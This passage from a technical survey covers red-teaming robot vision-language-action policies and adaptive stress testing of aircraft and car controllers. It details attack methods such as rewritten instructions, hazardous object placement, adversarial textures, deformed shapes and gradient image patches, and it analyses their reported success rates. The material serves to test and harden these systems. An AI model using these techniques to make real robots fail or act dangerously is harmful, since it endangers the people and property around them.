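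*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, which shares two authors with the DAERT paper, tests the idea on three-letter strings made from A, B, C and D. Of the 64 possible strings, only ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA earn a reward. Each first letter begins 16 strings, one of which is rewarded, so all four letters have the same value, 1/16, when the remaining letters are chosen uniformly at random. A standard reward-maximising method settled on ACD alone, and always choosing the letter with the highest uniform-policy value, Q, produced only BDC. The program found all four strings only when it sampled letters with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/ρ), where a larger ρ makes the choices more random. Much of the variety therefore comes from this sampling rule.

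Random words would almost never make a usable instruction, so the practical algorithm starts from a fluent language model. It represents Q as ρ times the change in each word's log-probability since the last round. In number puzzles with several correct answers, the algorithm kept more variety than GRPO. For one puzzle, it found 17 different solutions, compared with GRPO's 3.

This method favours openings that lead to many different failures and gives little weight to a failure that depends on one exact sentence. It suits a developer looking for broad weaknesses, but a search for rare, dangerous wordings would need a different method.

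### DAERT's results

The abstract by Tong and colleagues names π0 and OpenVLA as the targets and reports that average success fell from 93.33% to 5.85%. A secondary summary of the paper gives those figures for π0 alone and lists a separate fall for OpenVLA, from 76.5% to 6.25%. Because OpenVLA started that low, the 93.33% is unlikely to be an average over both models.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, breaks the π0 results down by attacker on two pages, *Robot Manipulation on LIBERO Spatial (Succ, Cos, LLM)* and *Robot Manipulation on LIBERO Goal (Succ, Cos, LLM)*. ERT is the prompted search by Karnik and colleagues. A language model assigned the variety scores, and higher scores appear to mean more variety.

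| Attacker | π0's success on Spatial | Variety on Spatial | π0's success on Goal | Variety on Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | – | 97.0% | – |
| ERT | 78.4% | 6.8 | 29.2% | 6.6 |
| GRPO | 23.8% | 5.3 | 6.6% | 3.7 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 17.0% | 3.2 | 3.4% | 4.8 |
| DAERT | 7.4% | 8.7 | 3.0% | 7.8 |

Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits the usual LIBERO protocol of 500 rollouts per suite. If each rate does come from 500 rollouts, these figures are far less noisy than SABER's.

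Training clearly beat prompting in these tests. Plain GRPO caused many more failures than ERT in both suites, though its attacks were less varied. On Goal, GRPO already caused so many failures that DAERT could add few more, so DAERT's gain there is mostly in variety. On Spatial, DAERT caused more failures than GRPO and its attacks were more varied. Dropping the KL penalty made GRPO cause more failures in both suites, but variety fell in one and rose in the other, so the penalty doesn't look like a dependable way to prevent a collapse in variety.

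The 7.4% on Spatial is surprisingly low for a suite in which the picture usually identifies the task. In the *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* tests described earlier, π0 scored 29% to 43% outside the Goal suite when told little more than "do something". If the two studies used comparable versions of π0, DAERT's detailed instructions did more harm than an almost empty one. If π0 had only failed to understand them, it should have done about as well as it did with the almost empty command, so the extra words seem to have disrupted its movements.

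Those words often add requirements to the task as well. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility* reproduces a 34-word rewrite of "Put the black bowl on the plate" that asks the robot to line up the bowl's centre with the plate, lower it gently and disturb nothing else. As in the earlier milk carton example, a failure on that instruction could come from the wording or from the extra requirements.

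### Attacks that carry over to other robots

An attack that works only on the model it was trained against is of limited use, since developers replace their models every few months. SABER's attacks also worked well on other models. Its failure attacker lowered the success rate of π0.5, the model it was trained against, by 16.7 points. The drop was 26.7 points for π0, 25 for DeepThinkVLA, 20 each for X-VLA and InternVLA-M1, and 15 for GR00T N1.5. DeepThinkVLA and InternVLA-M1 produce intermediate reasoning, which evidently didn't protect them. DeepThinkVLA had the worst result of all on Goal, where its success rate fell from 100% to 33%.

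Tong and colleagues report in their summary that the instructions DAERT wrote to make π0 fail also made OpenVLA fail in SimplerEnv and 3D-Diffuser fail in CALVIN, without further training. 3D-Diffuser is a very different kind of policy that works from three-dimensional points instead of flat images.

The most likely shared weakness is the memorised phrasing discussed earlier. An attacker that learns to avoid LIBERO's usual wording should make most policies trained on it fail more often. Such an attacker would have learned more about LIBERO's language than about any particular robot. Wu and colleagues' results include no baseline of random edits of the same size. If random edits did nearly as much damage, the attacker's choice of words would matter little.

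As with ERT, instructions that transfer between models may do so because they ask for the wrong task or a much harder one. DAERT's instructions left π0 and OpenVLA at almost the same success rate, about 6%, although OpenVLA started 17 points lower. The two models may share a weakness, or few robots may be able to satisfy the instructions within the time limit. SABER's short edits leave less room for extra requirements, though they can still change the task.

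### Why the two headline figures can't be compared

SABER's 20.6-point drop and DAERT's drop of 87 points come from different tests:

| | SABER | DAERT |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Up to 200 characters and four rounds of tool use, with a penalty for using them | Up to 50 words, with a similarity score of at least 0.6 |
| Policy attacked in training | π0.5 | π0 |
| Policies in the headline figure | Six | Apparently π0 alone |
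| Tasks | Three per suite, all kept out of training | Probably all ten per suite |
| Rollouts per policy and suite | 15 | Probably 500 |
| π0's success on Goal | 100% to 53% | 97% to 3% |
| π0's success on Spatial | 100% to 87% | 96% to 7% |

The choice of target matters because a robot that repeats a memorised movement whatever the instruction gives the attacker few failures to learn from. Watts and Cui cite a study in which even nonsensical instructions left accuracy intact for this reason. Including such a robot in the results also lowers the average drop in performance. Tong and colleagues left π0.5 out because it succeeded even with a "no action" prompt, according to the summary, but Wu and colleagues trained their attacker against it.

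The last two rows of the table are the closest to a fair comparison because both concern π0 on the same suites, but the amount of rewriting still differs greatly. The 34-word bowl instruction is about 180 characters longer than the original, which is close to SABER's limit. SABER's failure attacker, however, changed only 13 characters on average because extra edits reduced its reward. To find out which attacker is better, a tester could run both against π0 on the same unseen tasks, compare the robot's success at 10, 50 and 200 changed characters, and separately count the instructions that add requirements.

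## Searching over objects, layouts, lighting and textures

An attacker that changes only the scene can't accidentally ask the robot for a different task. The instruction is still "Put the bowl on the plate" when the attacker moves the plate, adds an object, tilts the camera, changes the tablecloth or bends the bowl. Most of these changes can be described with numbers, such as distances and angles, so the attacker can make a small change and see whether the robot fails more often. It is harder to tell whether a competent robot could still do the task.

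### Placing a hazard in the arm's path

RedVLA, the April 2026 project mentioned earlier, adds one hazardous object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, to a LIBERO scene. The object would have no effect in an empty corner of the table, so Zhang and colleagues first record the arm's movements in clean runs. They mark the places where the gripper closes, where it travels more than 5 centimetres in a second, and where it repeatedly moves up and down.

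A person puts the object in one of these places and runs a stand-in policy, adjusting the object until the stand-in does something dangerous with it. This takes three to five minutes per scene, and the team built 135 scenes. In some, a knife lies across the rim of the bowl the robot has to pick up.

The automated search starts from there. After each rollout of the target policy, the program picks an anchor point x*. If the aim is a collision, x* is the point on the gripper's path nearest to the object. If the aim is to make the robot pick the object up, x* is the nearest place where the gripper closed. The program then moves the object towards the anchor:

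p_{k+1} = p_k + α_k (x* − p_k) / ‖x* − p_k‖.

Here p_k is the object's position in rollout k, the fraction is a unit vector pointing from the object to the anchor, and α_k is the distance to move, which starts at 1 centimetre. If the new position would make objects overlap or the scene collapse, the program halves the distance until the scene is physically valid. The object only slides horizontally. The search ends when the robot performs the dangerous action or after ten iterations, so the object moves about ten centimetres at most.

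Zhang and colleagues call this gradient ascent, but the program treats closer positions as more dangerous instead of estimating how the danger changes with position. The search therefore takes very little compute, but it would miss a bottle that causes trouble from a distance, for example by making the robot misjudge where the plate is.

The table shows how often each policy did the dangerous thing and how far it got with its task in those rollouts. VLA-Adapter is a small VLA, and VLA-Adapter-Pro is an improved version.

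| Policy | All unsafe rollouts | Unsafe, task finished | Unsafe, task attempted | Unsafe, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 36.1% | 25.3% | 3.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 46.8% | 40.7% | 3.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 49.9% | 37.8% | 2.2% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 48.1% | 40.2% | 3.4% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 63.6% | 29.5% | 2.4% |

An attempt means the robot touched at least one task-relevant object, which it does not do in a collapse. π0.5 finished its task in 67% of all these rollouts, so about 95% of its successes were also unsafe. An ordinary success predicate would have passed all of these unsafe successes.

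Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable policies are also more vulnerable. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the averages give equal weight to ten groups that contain between 3 and 35 scenes. OpenVLA's low figure comes mainly from four groups with 14 scenes in total, most of which require a sequence such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it. OpenVLA completed such sequences only about a quarter of the time, so it rarely reached the dangerous step. If every scene counted equally, the rates would be about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5.

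### How much RedVLA's search adds

In the headline rates, an attack seems to count as successful if any of its iterations triggers the danger. The rates for a single run were much lower when Zhang and colleagues replayed the finished scenes to see whether they worked on other policies. π0.5 did the dangerous thing in 57.0% of runs in the hand-placed scenes, before any search, and in 59.3% of runs in scenes optimised against it. OpenVLA's rate rose from 38.7% to 45.9%.

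Careful placement and repeated attempts account for most of the headline figures. Given five attempts at each hand-placed scene, π0 took the dangerous action at least once in 82.6% of cases, compared with 93.2% for the search with up to ten iterations. The paper doesn't report the fair baseline, which would be ten attempts without moving the object.

The wording of the instruction made little difference. In a test of one policy, apparently π0, Zhang and colleagues replaced the instruction with random characters, and the robot still performed the dangerous action in 84.7% of rollouts. This fits the earlier evidence that these robots often repeat movements they learned for a familiar image, which would make a knife in the path of those movements dangerous whatever the instruction.

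### Do RedVLA's tasks stay solvable?

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding an object leaves the original solution available. All of their annotators also had to agree that a collision-free path existed. But in one group of three scenes, none of the six policies finished the task in any of its ten runs per scene, a total of 180 rollouts.

Five scenes about fire and electrical hazards show a similar pattern. No policy ever succeeded in more than 40% of them, and three policies scored exactly 40% in all ten runs. This is what one would expect if two scenes were easy and every policy failed the other three.

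No policy succeeded in the group where the danger was putting milk, water or a mug on a lit stove. Zhang and colleagues explain that the policies went for the hazardous object instead of the one they needed. All six policies learned from LIBERO and could easily share that weakness, so a scene that they all fail may still be solvable.

The paper's worked example may be impossible to complete. The instruction is to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, but a black book "replaces" the pot where the robot would normally grasp it. A competent robot could still do the task if the pot is elsewhere on the table, but not if the pot is gone. The example counts as feasible because the robot could avoid the book or turn off the stove, but neither action puts a pot on the stove.

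The paper's list of hazards also includes target objects that move progressively out of reach and objects that obstruct the destination. Both conflict with the claim that every task stays solvable. These hazards can cause robot damage, and in the six scenes that tested for repeated impacts or sustained force on the robot, success ranged from 3% to 37%. The 37%, from π0.5, proves that some of the six scenes are solvable, but not that all of them are. After moving an object, the search checks that the new scene is physically valid but doesn't repeat the feasibility check.

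Dangerous behaviour is a safety failure even when the task is impossible. A robot that can't find the pot could stop instead of putting a milk carton on a lit burner. But the fall in task success is not evidence of a weakness until someone shows that the task is possible, for instance by having a person steer the simulated arm through it.

### Searching 25 scene parameters with CMA-ES

RedVLA moves one object in a direction chosen in advance. Q-DEG, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, changes 25 numbers at once. These set each object's horizontal position, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the background and reflections. Nobody knows beforehand which combination will make the robot fail.

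Q-DEG explores the combinations with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a widely used method for searching over numbers without gradients. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over scenes, which starts as a tight cloud around the original scene. Each round has four steps:

1. It draws eight scenes from the cloud.
2. The robot attempts each scene four times, and the program scores the scene.
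3. The centre of the cloud moves towards the scenes with the highest scores.
4. The cloud stretches in the directions that led to high scores and narrows in the others.

Suppose the robot can handle a tilted camera or a bowl too far to the right, but not both. The highest-scoring scenes will combine the two changes, so the cloud stretches along the diagonal between them, and later batches tend to tilt the camera and move the bowl together. An attacker that varied one number at a time would miss this combination.

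Describing the shape of a cloud in 25 dimensions takes 325 numbers. Q-DEG's 800 scenes are only 80 per task if the program divides them equally among the suite's ten tasks. That is too few to learn the shape precisely, so much of the benefit probably comes from moving the cloud's centre.

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) had already used CMA-ES on smaller problems. It searched separately over an object's three rotation angles, four parameters of a light, and the position of a printed image on the table. On average, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time in the original scenes, 56% with random rotations and 83% with rotations found by the search. For lighting, the average was 38% with random settings and 63% with those found by the search. However, the rotations could turn an object any way up, which may have made some tasks much harder for any robot.

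### How Q-DEG keeps moving

If the score were just the failure rate, CMA-ES would converge on one bad combination. Q-DEG's archive and rising thresholds, described earlier, prevent this. As thresholds rise in the cells the cloud has already visited, scenes at its edge that land in empty cells score highest, so the cloud's centre moves towards them.

If no scene in a batch beats its cell's threshold, the program picks a filled cell at random and restarts the cloud around the scene with the highest failure rate in that cell. MAP-Elites also builds new designs from those it has stored.

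The archive uses activations from the start of the rollout, so two scenes in the same cell can later fail for different reasons. π0.5 starts from random noise, so Zhao and colleagues make an extra calculation with the noise set to zero to keep the same scene from changing cells by chance.

### What Q-DEG found in 3,200 rollouts

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random sampling near the original scene and with CMA-ES rewarded only for failure. All three methods used the same solver to repair scenes. They counted the scenes in which the robot both failed and succeeded at least once in four rollouts. CMA-ES kept returning to a few arrangements, but it found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT. Q-DEG found more of them than CMA-ES only on π0.5.

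This count includes many chance failures. π0.5 fails 1.6% of the time in the original scenes, so it has a 6% chance of failing at least once in four attempts. Even if the attacker changed nothing, about 50 of its 800 scenes would qualify.

A later test gives a better idea of how hard the scenes really were. Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of each method's qualifying scenes and ran the original robots in them again, with these success rates:

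| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Random sampling near the original | 29% | 56% | 77% |
| CMA-ES rewarded only for failure | 28% | 46% | 55% |
| Q-DEG | 55% | 47% | 38% |

A scene qualified only if it caused at least one failure in four attempts, so the robot's success rate on qualifying scenes was at most 75% during the search. When π0.5 retried the randomly sampled scenes, it succeeded 77% of the time, so many of them must have qualified by chance. It succeeded only 38% of the time on Q-DEG's scenes, so the search found real weaknesses in π0.5.

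For π0-FAST, by contrast, Q-DEG's scenes were the easiest of the three altered sets. The rising thresholds may explain this, because they make a mild failure in an empty cell worth as much as a severe one in a cell the search has already visited. Such thresholds are reasonable for a developer who wants varied training data, but a tester looking for the worst scenes might prefer plain failure maximisation on a weak robot.

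In the side experiment mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues sampled each of the 25 numbers evenly across its permitted range and found no usable scenes for π0-FAST and only 29 for OpenVLA-OFT. This happens because all 25 numbers change at once. If each had an 80% chance of staying within the limits a robot can handle, all 25 would do so in only 0.4% of scenes. A weak robot has narrower limits, so it fails nearly everywhere. Starting near the original scene and moving outwards avoids this by finding the region where the robot begins to fail.

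### Textures that look ordinary

Changes in appearance that aren't chosen to cause failure often do little harm. In *RoboLab*, ten backgrounds and four table textures reduced performance by less than 5%, and the policies still succeeded at least 90% of the time when light brightness varied 500-fold. A search can find much more damaging textures.

*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for natural-looking textures for objects such as a tablecloth. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. With the prompt and settings fixed, the starting noise determines the picture, so the attacker can search over pictures by changing the noise. Most of the results look fairly natural because the model learned to produce natural-looking pictures.

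The starting noise has 16,384 numbers, too many to explore directly with a few rollouts, so Xia and colleagues trained a smaller network to propose starting noise. The network first learned by imitating examples that had worked in an earlier search, then by reinforcement learning. A filter rejects garish or very noisy pictures before the simulator runs them.

For the first quarter of the search, the reward measures only how much the texture shifts the robot's attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence its network. The program then adds the failure rate. For the last 45% of the search, it also rewards changes in the robot's movements, path and final position. Rewarding attention shifts and movement changes gives the attacker something to learn from before it finds its first failure, but it can also favor a texture that changes the robot's path without stopping it from doing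 the task. Xia and colleagues limit this problem by using separate validation rollouts to choose the final texture. The search isn't a black-box attack, because it needs attention data from inside the robot's network.

The tests of DMT-Attack's chosen textures covered π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT in all four LIBERO suites, with starting positions that the search had not used. In episodes where the robot succeeded with a plain reference image, the textures made it fail 57.9% of the time, compared with 19.7% for random natural textures.

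The second figure overstates the harm from random textures because it counts episodes that changed from success to failure and ignores those that changed the other way. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT's overall success rose from 60% to 67% with a random texture, yet the attack success rate was 33%. Across all eight combinations of robot and suite, overall success fell from 84% with the reference image to 79% with random textures and 40% with DMT-Attack's textures. Measured by overall success, the search made an even bigger difference.

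The reference image, a plain block of colour in the upper left of the camera image, also lowered performance. OpenVLA-OFT scored only 60% on the Object suite with it, far below its usual LIBERO results. The attack textures covered the same region. A real tablecloth would lie under the objects and change shape with the camera angle, so these results don't show how well an attack printed on a tablecloth would work.

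The textures were less effective on new tasks. When Xia and colleagues chose a texture on five tasks and tested it on five others, π0.5 failed in 34.7% of the episodes it had passed with the reference image. In a separate test, textures chosen on one suite worked about as well on other suites as on their own, with averages of 37.5% and 35.7%. The textures seem to disturb the robot's vision in general, not just on a particular task.

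Their attacker also beat two evolution strategies that searched without a trained proposal network, reaching 57.9% against 33.8% for the better strategy. However, it started with the 200 rollouts from the earlier search. In a smaller experiment with three rounds of training, it reached 33.3% with those rollouts and 0% without them. After 24 rounds, the difference was smaller, at 37.0% with them and 29.6% without.

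### Changing an object's shape

Changing an object's colour affects only what the robot sees, but changing its shape also affects where the fingers touch it and whether it slips. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small deformations that make robots fail. They tested specialised controllers for grasping objects, plugging in connectors and opening drawers, not VLAs.

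A simulator represents an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. The attacker chooses points on the mesh to move, called handles, and points to hold still, called anchors. A solver then bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. For example, pulling a few handles inwards could narrow a bottle's waist without tearing the surface or moving the whole bottle. GPT-4o uses pictures of the object to suggest handles that could affect the task while keeping the shape plausible. It was less reliable for industrial parts such as USB connectors, so a person can choose the handles instead.

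The search samples a population of deformations, tests each one with the robot's frozen policy from many starting positions, and copies those on which the robot succeeds least often. It then changes only a random subset of the handles in each copy, so that it can keep a dent that causes failures while adjusting the shape elsewhere.

For 22 household objects, the search lowered grasping success by 76% in relative terms, so a success rate of 90% would fall to about 22%. When Goel and colleagues limited the average distance that the handles used to deform the objects could move, the drop was still 58%. Random deformation with the same handles cut success by 65%, so the search added 11 percentage points. A tester with little time could get most of the effect by trying random shapes and keeping those that the robot grasps least reliably.

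The method limits how strange a shape can become but doesn't test whether another robot could handle it. In the connector task, retrained controllers later succeeded on the deformed plugs most of the time, so the task was possible. Goel and colleagues had no such evidence for the grasping shapes. Their method also doesn't show why a particular shape causes failure, so someone still has to watch the rollouts.

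### Gradient attacks on the image

An attacker with access to the robot's weights can calculate how the next movement would change if any pixel changed, and can adjust thousands of pixels together. This is much faster than running a rollout for every change. But there is no usable gradient for task failure, because the success predicate returns only 0 or 1 and the simulator doesn't provide gradients through its physics. Gradient attacks therefore maximise a substitute, or proxy. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, use a simple one:

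L = ‖A − M(I′, T)‖².

The attack maximizes the difference between the correct movement, A, and M(I′, T), the movement the robot makes when it receives the altered image I′ and instruction T.

A robot can move differently than it did in the clean run and still succeed. For example, it can reach the bowl from the left or the right, or correct an early mistake. In their CMA-ES search, Liu and colleagues therefore reward movements that differ from the clean run, but add a much larger bonus if the robot fails.

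An attack can score higher on a proxy for failure yet cause fewer failures. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) optimised small coloured patches against OpenVLA with several objectives and measured how far each patch pushed the robot's movements towards their limits. One patch caused an average deviation of 14.5% and a failure rate of 89.7%. Another caused a smaller deviation, 11.4%, but a higher failure rate, 99.5%, so an attacker choosing by deviation would have picked the less effective patch.

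The failure rate also depends on which movement the patch targets. When Wang and colleagues tried to force one of the gripper's rotations to zero, the robot failed 68% of the time, compared with 87% or more when they targeted any other single movement. They suggest that many tasks don't need that rotation. Still, their best patches caused failure in every rollout, so a poor proxy for failure can produce a very effective attack when the attacker has the model's weights and the robot is weak.

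Later proxies are meant to be closer to what makes a task fail. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) designs a patch using only the opening part of a rollout. The patch is meant to break the link between the instruction and the target object, and to make the arm's path more curved.

In tests by Xia and colleagues, three patch methods from this line of work reached attack success rates of 40% to 45%, compared with 57.9% for the texture search. All the methods could choose among four candidates using real rollouts. A tester with access to the weights could combine the approaches by generating many patches with gradients, which takes little compute, and then using the simulator to find which ones make the robot fail.

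## Disturbances chosen while the robot is acting

An attacker that rewrites an instruction or moves a plate makes its choice before the robot starts. One that acts during the rollout can wait until the gripper is closing on the bowl, then push the arm, add an error to the camera's reading or send a person across the robot's path. A small disturbance can do a lot of damage if it is well timed. π0, for example, plans up to a second of movement at once. If the robot carries out the whole plan before it uses a new image, a push near the start goes uncorrected for most of that second.

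The search is also much larger. With three possible pushes at each of 50 time steps, there are 3⁵⁰ sequences, or about 7 × 10²³. Almost any robot fails if the pushes are hard enough, so the search must favor ordinary ones. Engineers who test aircraft and cars worked on both problems years before anyone attacked a VLA.

### The most likely path to failure

Their best-known method is adaptive stress testing (AST), which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Let x_t be the disturbance at time step t, s_t the state of the simulator, and p(x_t | s_t) the probability of that disturbance according to a model of the robot's surroundings. For a rollout of T steps, AST maximises

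p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}),

subject to the final state being a failure.

To use reinforcement learning, AST treats the search as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The frozen robot is again part of the attacker's environment, but the attacker now takes an action, the disturbance, at every time step. In the version that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, the reward has three parts:

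- At each step before the end, the attacker receives ln p(x_t | s_t), which is closer to zero for likelier disturbances.
- If the rollout ends in failure, it receives 0.
- If the rollout ends without a failure, it receives −α − βd, where α is a large penalty, d measures how far the rollout was from failing, and β can be zero.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among sequences that cause a failure, the likeliest earns the most.

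Suppose an arm carries a bowl to a plate in five time steps. At each step, there is no push with probability 0.6, a gentle push to the left with probability 0.2, a gentle push to the right with probability just under 0.2, and a violent shove with probability 0.0001. It takes five gentle pushes to the left to put the bowl beside the plate, while one shove at the end throws it across the room. With α = 100 and β = 0, the rewards are:

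| Sequence | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five gentle pushes to the left, bowl misses the plate | 0.00032 | −8.0 | 0 | −8.0 |
| Four steps without a push, then a shove | 0.000013 | −11.3 | 0 | −11.3 |
| No pushes, bowl lands on the plate | 0.078 | −2.6 | −100 | −102.6 |

AST selects the small miss over the shove because the miss is about 25 times as likely. An attacker rewarded for the bowl's distance from the plate would choose the shove. The penalty has to be large because, with α = 5, leaving the robot alone would score −7.6, which is higher than either failure.

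The distance term works like the graded rewards described earlier, and a tester could use a temporal-logic score for d. Because the attacker controls every source of randomness, each sequence either always causes a failure or never does, so a large enough α ensures that a near miss never outranks a failure. For π0, the attacker would also have to control the random noise the model uses to compute its movements. The probability of that noise is known because the developers chose its distribution.

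Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies to single paths and not to the robot's overall chance of failing, because there may be millions of other paths that are each only slightly less likely. If the search settles on a path that isn't the most likely failure, that path's likelihood isn't an upper limit even for single paths.

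### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace TCAS. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The attacker controlled how they flew the rest of the time, using a traffic model built from radar data.

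The prototype came as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the attacker worked through the simulator's random numbers. At each step it chose a seed, which is a number that fixes what the random-number generator produces next. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight. A method called Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of seed sequences and, at each branch, picks the seed with the highest value of

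Q + c√(ln N / n).

Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for rarely tried seeds, so the search keeps returning to them.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft tests. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often near-collisions occur. In almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters.

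In some failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb. That pilot's aircraft was now the lower one, so climbing took it towards the other. The three-aircraft cases included a design problem. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and end up following the same climb rate as they converged. The developers already knew about this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds failures that matter to them.

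### Failures of one system but not another

A developer replacing an old controller mainly needs to know what the new one does worse. To find this out, Lee and colleagues run the two systems in side-by-side simulators with the same seeds. The attacker earns a reward when the new system fails and loses the same amount when the old one does. The reward also includes both systems' distances from failure and the likelihood of both paths.

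The search covered 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. It found 28 paths, from 10 encounters, that led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search, for near-collisions with TCAS but not with ACAS X, found 39 paths from 22 encounters. Encounter counts are the better comparison because paths from the same encounter may be almost the same failure. Where ACAS X did worse, it was often because it warned pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing fast.

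Differential testing also helps show whether an attack is solvable. If the old controller copes, a competent robot can succeed, which is the idea behind the regret reward described earlier. But once the two systems behave differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators, so the old system may have had an easier flight. A tester could check this by replaying the recorded disturbances, rather than the seeds, on both systems.

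### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The attacker controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The car's controller was deliberately poor and ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the scene as input and outputs a disturbance directly. Seeds have no meaningful order, so tree search can't infer that a seed next to a good one will also be good. A network can learn that similar walking speeds have similar effects. In the table, rewards closer to zero mean more likely collisions.

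| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search without sensor noise | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −104 | −52 |

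The paper says deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but in the second scenario it needed 43% as many. The tree-search figures are the average number of steps over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. A single tree-search run took about 18,500 steps in the second scenario, far fewer than deep learning used. In the other two scenarios, it took about 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep learning. The network was therefore better on the harder problems, but its advantage was much smaller than the one shown in the table.

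Its collisions may not be the most likely ones either. The reward at each step is −ln(1 + M) instead of the log-likelihood, where M is the disturbance's distance from the expected one in standard deviations. One disturbance of ten standard deviations has a penalty of ln 11, or 2.4, while the penalties for ten disturbances of one standard deviation add up to 6.9. The paper models the pedestrian with a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which the penalty at each step should be M²/2, giving totals of 50 and 5. The reward is therefore higher for one large swerve than for a series of slight ones, although the model makes the large swerve far less likely.

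In the first and third scenarios, a pedestrian moved into the car's path, and Koren and colleagues concluded that such collisions give the car's designer nothing to fix. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. The second scenario did expose a fault in the car, which reacted too late to a pedestrian who simply kept walking.

All of these searches started from one fixed position. In a follow-up, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained one network on a range of starting positions and speeds. The network receives the starting conditions and its own previous action and keeps a memory of the rollout, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state.

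### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Even a million steps is too many for a simulator that renders realistic images. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search in a cheap simulator first and use the result to guide a search in the detailed one. They adapt the backward algorithm, a way of learning a long task from one demonstration by practising the end first:

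1. AST finds a failure in the cheap simulator.
2. The program carries out the same disturbances in the detailed simulator and records the states along the way.
3. The attacker starts ten steps before the end of that recording and trains until it causes a failure.
4. The starting point moves back four steps and training continues, until the attacker can cause the failure from the beginning.
5. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the program rejects the original failure as a product of the cheap simulator.

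The attacker only ever has to solve a short problem, because it has already learned how to cause a failure from the later states. It can also depart from the recording, which helps when the original disturbances don't quite cause a failure in the detailed simulator.

The tests used the crosswalk again, with four kinds of difference between the simulators. The last three columns show the number of steps in the detailed simulator until the first failure.

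| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Direct search | Backward algorithm, new attacker | Backward algorithm, attacker trained in the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filtering of sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
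| No laser-based perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | – |

The method used between 4.7% and 44.1% of the detailed steps that a direct search needed when the attacker started from scratch. In the third row, a new attacker saved 26,200 detailed steps but needed 112,000 simple ones, so the method saves time only if a simple step takes less than 23% as long as a detailed one. That was surely true in a trial with NVIDIA's DriveSim, where 4,060 detailed steps took ten hours, or about nine seconds each.

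Reusing the attacker from the less detailed simulator worked best in the trials where it succeeded, but in others it found no failure where a new attacker did. The method may also miss failures that exist only in the detailed simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this bias because they want to find an instructive failure, but they warn that it could badly distort an estimate of the total failure probability.

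### Sampling many failures instead of one

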